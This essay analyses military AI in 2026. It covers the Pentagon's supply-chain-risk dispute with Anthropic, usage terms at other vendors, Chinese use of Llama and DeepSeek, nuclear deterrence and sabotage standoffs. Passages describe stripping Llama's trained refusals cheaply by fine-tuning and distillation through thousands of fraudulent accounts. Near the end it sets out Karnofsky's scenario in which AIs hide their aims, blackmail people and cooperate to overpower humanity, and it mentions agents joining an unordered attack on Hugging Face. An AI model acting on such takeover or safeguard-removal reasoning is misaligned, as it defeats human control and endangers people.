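A headquarters can't use a model that its supplier has withdrawn, even if the model passed every test. A company that runs a model on its own servers can control it by setting terms of use, training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask, and closing accounts. The company loses most of this control when the model runs somewhere else.

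| Means of control | Company's own servers | Closed military network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The company can detect and punish breaches | A contract, but the company can't see breaches | A licence that a foreign army can ignore |
| Trained refusals | Work, though users sometimes get around them | Work, unless the company supplies a version without them | The user can train them away |
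| Monitoring | The company can check the prompts | None by the company, unless the contract allows it | None |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | The company can only refuse new versions | None |

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the monitoring software gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its limits on military use existed only in contract, so it could have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

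Open-weight models are even harder to control. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from one of Meta's large Llama models for less than $200.

### How the companies loosened their rules

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its ban on military use. The next month OpenAI agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

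Anthropic also loosened its restrictions. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but still prohibited weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the permitted uses.

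### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, the government can legally buy records about citizens, and a model could combine them into a detailed profile of each person.

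The Pentagon answered that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in either of the excluded uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides mainly disagreed about who should set the limits.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them "in real time" if it needed one. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. RedState identifies the operation as the January raid on Venezuela, based on media reports that Anthropic gave the court.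 But Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

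The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. A day later, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The designations put far more pressure on Anthropic than the loss of its contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, because other customers might leave too.

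### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The 2010 law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising official policy, and that the government had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

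Lin relied partly on the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

In the other case, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law in this case, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, for example to disrupt its use. Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department had "ample support" for its decision. He pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions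 into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

The majority decided that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The test is the effect on the product, so a restriction trained into the model for good reasons can still count as manipulation. Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, because he thought the department acted over a refused contract term, not Anthropic's campaign for AI regulation.

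Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported her warning that a contractor would in future have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

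The technical facts partly support each side. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But an armed force also needs new versions, which Anthropic trains. The company could train a refusal into the next version, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it if it appeared only in rare situations.

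However, any supplier could add a hidden restriction. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them adequately (Fortune (2026)). If that is right, switching to ChatGPT or Grok doesn't remove the risk, and the department has to trust that the new suppliers have less reason to add such a restriction.

The evidence of past refusals is also weaker than it sounds. In the incident the government repeatedly cited in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

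Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on behalf of a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers but a weaker one for the designation, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

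### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been made public by early December.

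Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it refuses, because Morse chose only cases in which it stepped in.

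For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, but the one under the 2010 law does not. According to Mondaq, contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but they can generally still use it in unrelated business.

### What replaced Claude, and on what terms?

The Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days of 5 March, or by 1 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department hasn't confirmed that it finished by then. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

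In that interview Michael also claimed that Anthropic's terms banned weapons development. His claim conflicts with RedState's list of permitted uses, so he may have meant older or commercial terms.

Replacing the model therefore took six to seven months overall, though the switch in Maven was finished much earlier. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He published no measurements, and he had led the negotiations with Anthropic. The comparison may also favour ChatGPT because users were comparing its newer versions with a Claude model from months earlier.

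Michael called it a mistake to have depended on a single model. With several suppliers on the secret networks, the others can replace any one that withdraws, so each has much less power to insist on its own limits.

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and published parts of it. Google's and xAI's terms are known only from press reports.

| Company | General rule | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
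|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (rejected terms) | Most military uses | Excluded | Excluded |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, a clause added days later | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control |
| Google (The Information, April 2026) | Any lawful government purpose | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight | The same |
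| xAI (Axios, February 2026) | All lawful uses | No known limit | No known limit |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to existing policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and a weapon that complies with the directive probably complies with the contract too. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits later by changing its policy. The company also says its models will run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and that its security-cleared staff will stay involved. If so, OpenAI has kept some of the monitoring that Anthropic lacked, but outsiders can't check how this works on a secret network.

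Google's reported terms are weaker still, because they give the company no right to veto lawful operations and require it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The Pentagon has not published its agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and the other suppliers on its most secret networks.

### Chinese military use of Llama and DeepSeek

A rival can avoid such negotiations by using an open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues so it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Llama's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could only call the project unauthorised. It also dismissed the Llama version as outdated.

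Chinese forces no longer need an American model. In October 2025 Reuters found that a dozen tenders issued that year by Chinese military bodies named DeepSeek, while only one named an Alibaba model. DeepSeek now publishes its main models under a licence that allows any use. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Like the figures for the American planning tools, these measure speed but not accuracy.

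A tender shows only what a military office wants to buy. There is no public evidence of Chinese forces using these models in combat, or of how often the models are wrong.

Closed models can help rivals too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, to copy some of the original's abilities without having its parameters. It can keep using the answers it has collected even after its accounts are closed.

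### What chips and data can limit

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and has since changed them repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would permit sales of the stronger H200.

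These controls can slow the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips or more, but they can do little to keep an army from running an existing one. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. A single server with eight H20 chips has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model.

Even very heavy military use needs few chips by national standards. Maven processed about 20 billion tokens on its busiest day. At an illustrative rate of 2,000 tokens a second, an eight-chip server would process about 173 million tokens a day, so 116 servers with a total of 928 chips could handle that load. DeepSeek says it used 2,048 chips for the main training run of its V3 model. A government that gives its army priority could find 928 chips even if its companies are short of them.

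Chip export controls matter more for the quality of future models, because developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. But the controls also encourage China to develop its own chips. The US government also briefly planned to control exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. The rule would have exempted open-weight models anyway.

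Military data may be a tighter limit. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have few recent combat records for training or testing a model. They can use exercises, simulations and public material from Ukraine, but a model trained on a simulation that gets the enemy wrong will learn the same mistake. American forces have records from several recent wars, though these help only if they are correct and staff can find them.

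### What does a four-month lag mean?

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trail the best closed models by four months (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, May 2026). The gap was about seven months on The Last Ones, a British cyber range.

Open-weight models' four-month lag behind closed ones can be shorter than the time an armed force needs to approve software. Suppose one army buys the best closed model but takes six months to install it, while its rival installs an open-weight model in one month. The first army's model is then six months behind the frontier, and its rival's is five. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models is therefore important if it wants to benefit from its access to closed ones.

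How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. A model from four months ago is probably good enough to find a mention of closed airspace in a diplomatic cable. In cyber operations, AISI estimated in February that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. A country with that lead could find software flaws and repair its own systems before a rival's models discover the same flaws.

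The four-month gap is also an average based on test scores, and developers can train their models to do well on well-known tests. The gap may be wider on unfamiliar military problems. It may also be wider than the public comparison suggests when companies hold back their best models or share them only with their own government.

The lag would grow if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their models. DeepSeek or another Chinese company could do this for commercial reasons or on its government's orders, and still supply the Chinese army privately. Other armed forces would keep the models they had already downloaded but get no newer ones.

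## Would all this add up to a decisive advantage?

A decisive advantage lets its holder defeat or coerce a rival with losses it is willing to accept. An army that loses half as many soldiers for each town it captures has an advantage, but it may still be unable to make the enemy's government give in. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gave two examples in an interview published in March 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Vietnam and the Taliban both outlasted the United States, even though it had far better technology.

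Some definitions are stricter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book, meant a lead large enough for complete world domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. A country could therefore have a decisive advantage over a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons, but not over Russia or China.

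### How small gains could become a large one

If an armed force becomes 20% more effective in each of five fields (planning, supply, drones, weapons development, and cyber and information operations) and the gains multiply, it becomes about 2.5 times as effective overall (1.2⁵ = 2.49). The gains multiply when each field builds on the others. Better supply brings more drones to the front, better software helps more of them hit their targets, and better intelligence sends them to more valuable targets. But the gains don't multiply when a single shortage limits the whole force. For example, a force with 1,000 missiles left can fire only 1,000, even if its staff has planned strikes that need 2,000.

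The case for a much larger advantage is that AI could speed up AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. The copies would nominally equal a million researchers, but in the example AI development becomes only ten times faster overall, so a decade of progress would take a year.

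Such a speed-up would make a short lead matter much more. At the rate AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would allow tasks about 360 times as long (1.8¹⁰). The leader could also use its better models to speed up its research further, so the gap might keep growing. Physical weapons would improve more slowly because of the bottlenecks in testing and production.

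The events of 2026 don't yet support this premise. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project but couldn't reach a sound result. Open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May, though we can't tell from a single estimate whether the gap is growing.

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. Four of them closely match the military tasks: strategy, hacking, persuasion and technology research. Models have so far shown the most ability in hacking. They are persuasive in paid experiments and useful for the engineering side of research, but nobody has shown that they are good at strategy in a real war. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom means abilities superior to those of other agents nearby, so a model that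 is good at breaking into networks gives its owner no superpower if the enemy's model is equally good.

The answer therefore depends mainly on the speed of change. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He saw little reason to think AI was exceptional without rapid change.

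### What Lanchester's square law shows

A simple model shows how far better equipment can make up for smaller numbers. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy. Write A and B for the number of units on each side, and a and b for the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units:

dA/dt = −b·B and dB/dt = −a·A

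Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still firing, so a·A² − b·B² stays constant during the battle, where A and B are the numbers of units on each side and a and b are their quality. The side with the higher value of quality times numbers squared wins. Numbers are squared because a larger side fires more shots and also has more units to lose, so 500 units match 1,000 only if each is four times as effective (4 × 500² = 1,000²). The force whose gains multiplied to 2.49 could match an enemy only 1.58 times its size, because √2.49 = 1.58.

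*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues at RAND, 2026) applies this kind of model to air combat. As reported in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, 300 advanced jets, able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost, face 950 simpler drones. The drones win because their strength in the model is 950², or 902,500, while the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000.

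The result depends heavily on what "nine for one" means.

| Assumption | Jets left | Drones left |
|---|---|---|
| Square law: each jet is nine times as effective as a drone | 0 | 304 |
| Each lost jet costs the enemy nine drones, whatever the numbers | 194 | 0 |

In the first case, the jets shoot down only about two drones for each jet they lose, because they are outnumbered from the start. The second case could apply if the jets attack from beyond the drones' range and can leave when they choose.

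The square law assumes that all units are within range, know where the enemy is, switch to a new target as soon as they destroy one, and remain equally effective throughout. It leaves out terrain, supply, reinforcements, morale and retreat. Real battles rarely meet these conditions. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that the law could reproduce American losses at Iwo Jima, but he had estimated its attrition rates from the same battle. When Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested several versions on daily data from Kursk and the Ardennes in 2004, none fitted particularly well.

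The law is therefore a poor way to predict who would win a war with AI, but it does explain why a country might prefer many adequate drones to a few excellent ones. Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI with "mass". A language model can help write the drones' software, but the country would still need the factory capacity to build 950 of them.

### Five reasons to expect less

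Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay say a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about what to do given one's goals, and an action, according to Georgia Tech's summary of their argument. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that both are often missing in war. They expect uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy rather than "decisive shifts in military power", according to the abstract reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022).

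Much of what happened in 2026 supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. Faster targeting could not correct an old record of the school in Minab, and faster strikes did not settle what political result the United States could get from Iran. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits their prediction that military AI would cause controversy. But Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, and today's models also propose and compare options, which is closer to judgement than the predictions they had in mind. The division of work between AI and people has changed since 2022, and it may change again.

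Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power only as it spreads through a whole economy, which takes decades and many people with ordinary engineering skills. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, for example, but many American factories did not reorganise production around electric motors until the 1920s. The country that spreads the technology most widely can therefore overtake the one that invented it.

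First use has spread much faster this time, as the user numbers for Maven and GenAI.mil show. Deeper use looks more like Ding's account, because most GenAI.mil users seem to use it only occasionally and poor records still hold back the Defense Logistics Agency. Ding also expects some country to gain a lot eventually, so his argument works better against a sudden advantage than against a lasting one.

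Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiment on automation bias, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new way of fighting spreads slowly if it is expensive or if an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for instance, but the American and Japanese navies built their fleets around carriers and used them to greater effect in the Second World War. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, also treats organisational adaptation as one of four conditions for a military revolution, and thinks AI is unlikely to change military affairs fundamentally.

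Transportation Command's experience of seating engineers beside its operators fits this premise. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists the ways such projects commonly fail, including models that are never used outside the laboratory and staff who lack the training to use them. But an armed force that reorganises well would have a lead that is harder to copy than a model, because a rival can download an open-weight model in a day but could take years to retrain its headquarters.

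In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that since 1918 the way armies use their forces has mattered more than their technology. Troops can survive very powerful weapons if they spread out, use cover and coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery, but they suffer terrible losses if they don't.

The war in Ukraine partly supports Biddle's premise, because nets and camouflage have made guided drones less effective. But troops who must stay dispersed to hide can't easily mass for an attack. The air campaign against Iran is a weak test of his theory, since the theory mainly concerns land battles and the United States did not try to conquer the country.

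Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a model can do from what people use it for, and expect AI's effects to take decades to spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations are cautious. The study of GitHub developers supports the distinction, because a huge rise in code brought only a modest rise in releases.

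Caution seems to slow the Pentagon less, given Hegseth's push for speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives good reason to doubt that skill on a test quickly leads to practical results. But it explicitly leaves out military AI, so it can't be used to judge how quickly a government that fears losing a war will take risks.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest limit on any military advantage. It depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves this ability intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which removes it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, named three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability: destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, disabling the systems that order their launch, and shooting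 down the missiles that remain.

#### Finding the weapons

Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect a submarine's wake. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) also suggests using satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which he says can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow them.

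These drones are the weak point of his plan. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number. A defender could also jam the sensors, sabotage them near its own coast or play recorded submarine sounds underwater. He cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

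AI has a better chance of finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Governments already have many pictures of these launchers, and software could search satellite images for them far faster than people can. But the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive the launchers faster between hiding places. RAND's Edward Geist argues that AI may also improve deception and so help deterrence survive, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

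An attacker also has to find every target at the same time. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is only 33% (0.99¹¹⁰). To raise it to 95%, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each target. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

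Whether partial success would be enough is a political question. Many scholars think that a first strike makes no sense if any substantial retaliation is possible. Supporters of "damage limitation", long an aim of US policy, see a big difference between losing two cities and twenty. AI that found 295 of 300 weapons would matter greatly to them, and an enemy who feared being exposed in this way might give way sooner in a crisis.

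#### Disabling the command system

The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI agents might find flaws in its networks or a rival's, and even a short delay could give an attacker time to hit more launchers. This is the most uncertain of the three routes because the relevant systems are secret. The British tests show that agents can get through a hardened network when nobody is actively defending it. It would be much harder to disable several separate systems that a state guards more closely than almost anything else.

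An attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real network, because a trial run could look like the start of a nuclear war. The attacker could practice on a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the network. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order a strike if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch its missiles if Soviet leaders appeared to be dead.

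#### Stopping the missiles that are left

If ten missiles survive a first strike, a defence that stops each one 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of stopping them all (0.9¹⁰). Decoys make interception harder and usually cost less than interceptors. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but a rival can hide what its decoys look like or stage misleading missile tests.

Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In his example, an enemy missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender can't keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender could afford to build more than enough. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

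Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, 31% to 51% of spending goes on production, including materials, parts and technicians. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require the companies to save two thirds to four fifths of their production costs. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too, and gives the example of a satellite instrument that costs over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is unlikely if its AI is only a few months behind.

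#### Where the balance lies

Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create a dangerous period if it progresses faster than states can adapt, and Pimpale accepts that a rival could respond at first by building more launchers. They disagree about whether the rival's responses would stay affordable and arrive in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that deterrent forces change slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Nets and decoys are much quicker to deploy, so Winter-Levy's argument is stronger for mobile launchers than for ageing submarines or command networks.

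A leader would also have to trust the AI enough to act on its output. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI assessment that every Chinese weapon had been found, since nobody could test the assessment beforehand. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, which could make them trust such an assessment too easily.

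Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that AI has made a disarming strike possible against a major nuclear power. Fear of such a strike could still do harm by leading states to build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them or automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites two American authors, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. Such a system would discourage a first strike but make a false alarm more dangerous.

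### Why rivals might sabotage the leader

A country that seems close to a decisive advantage gives its rivals a reason to act before it gets there. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In their account, no great power would let another build an AI vastly more capable than people, because it could lose either to that country or to an AI that its makers couldn't control. A rival would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the model's training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and bomb it only as a last resort. If every government knows this, none should try to win outright.

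Wang had a commercial interest in the subject, since his company, Scale AI, won the Thunderforge contract the same month the strategy appeared. The argument doesn't depend on that interest, but it does require sabotage to be possible and visible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a stable standoff would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it. None of its precedents, which include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, involved two countries that could destroy each other.

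Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies protect their data centres well enough to stop covert sabotage, rivals are left with only the threat of a missile attack. Bombing a data centre also does little to stop the leader from using models it has already copied elsewhere. An army could run a workload like Maven's on fewer than a thousand chips spread over many buildings.

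There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a rival's AI project for this reason. In 2026, rivals are accused of copying, as in Anthropic's complaint about the 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copying is what one would expect from rivals that think they can still catch up. A government that believed it was about to fall behind permanently would have much less to lose from an attack.

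### If the AI acts for itself

All these arguments assume that the country that builds the AI controls it. Holden Karnofsky doesn't take this for granted. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people, if enough of them worked together to do it.

He starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and do research on weapons.

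Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the AIs by switching the computers off. The AIs could behave well until they had a real chance of success, recruit or blackmail people who would rent property for them, and hide what they were doing on a company's servers. By then, people might also have put them in charge of many robots and weapons. A balance of power between companies or countries would not help if the AIs on all sides cooperated.

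The July attack on Hugging Face supports one part of this argument, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. It gives much less support to the rest, because OpenAI contained the agents and they didn't acquire territory, factories or lasting control of computers. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity, and leaves their reasons to other essays.

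The danger grows as an armed force hands more over to AI. An agent that drafts supply requests can do limited harm, but a network of agents that commands drones, repairs its own software and orders its own spare parts would already have some of what the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would need to seize. Building such a network before an enemy does would not help if neither side could control it. Cold Takes therefore rejects the view that a country only has to build powerful AI first.

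### What is a lead of months worth?

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI rapidly improves itself. Outside that scenario, a lead matters only from when the leader starts using a new capability until its rival matches or counters it.

In the following example, the leader gets a new model in month 0 and takes six months to test it and put it into service.

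| What the rival does | Rival is ready in | Leader's window |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a similar model in month 4 and takes six months to introduce it | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Gets a similar model in month 4 and takes one month | Month 5 | None |
| Has no similar model, but sees the first use and puts up nets and decoys within two months | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Can't copy the capability and needs new equipment, which takes five years after the first use | Month 66 | 5 years |

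An advantage in software doesn't last long because rivals can copy it quickly, and a rival doesn't always need an equally good model. Grossman and Goldman write that smaller, specialised models found some of the same security flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. They think understanding the data and getting a good enough model into service matter more than having the latest one. They also suggest attacking the enemy's AI at every step, from the data it learns from to the system that uses its output. This may let a rival weaken the leader's model even if it can't build a better one.

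Countermeasures don't have to be advanced, as the nets and fibre-optic cables in Ukraine show. The side that is ahead then has to adapt, so its lead is worth more if it can produce a new surprise every few months than if it has a single very good one.

The last row of the table is the dangerous exception, but a capability that takes a rival five years to counter usually requires the leader to build a lot of new equipment too. Thousands of satellites or underwater drones take years to build, and other countries would notice. Winter-Levy worries more about software that suddenly gets much better at analysing intelligence a country already collects. A rival might not notice the improvement and so wouldn't start to counter it. The leader could keep that advantage for a long time in peacetime, but using it in a war would begin to reveal it.
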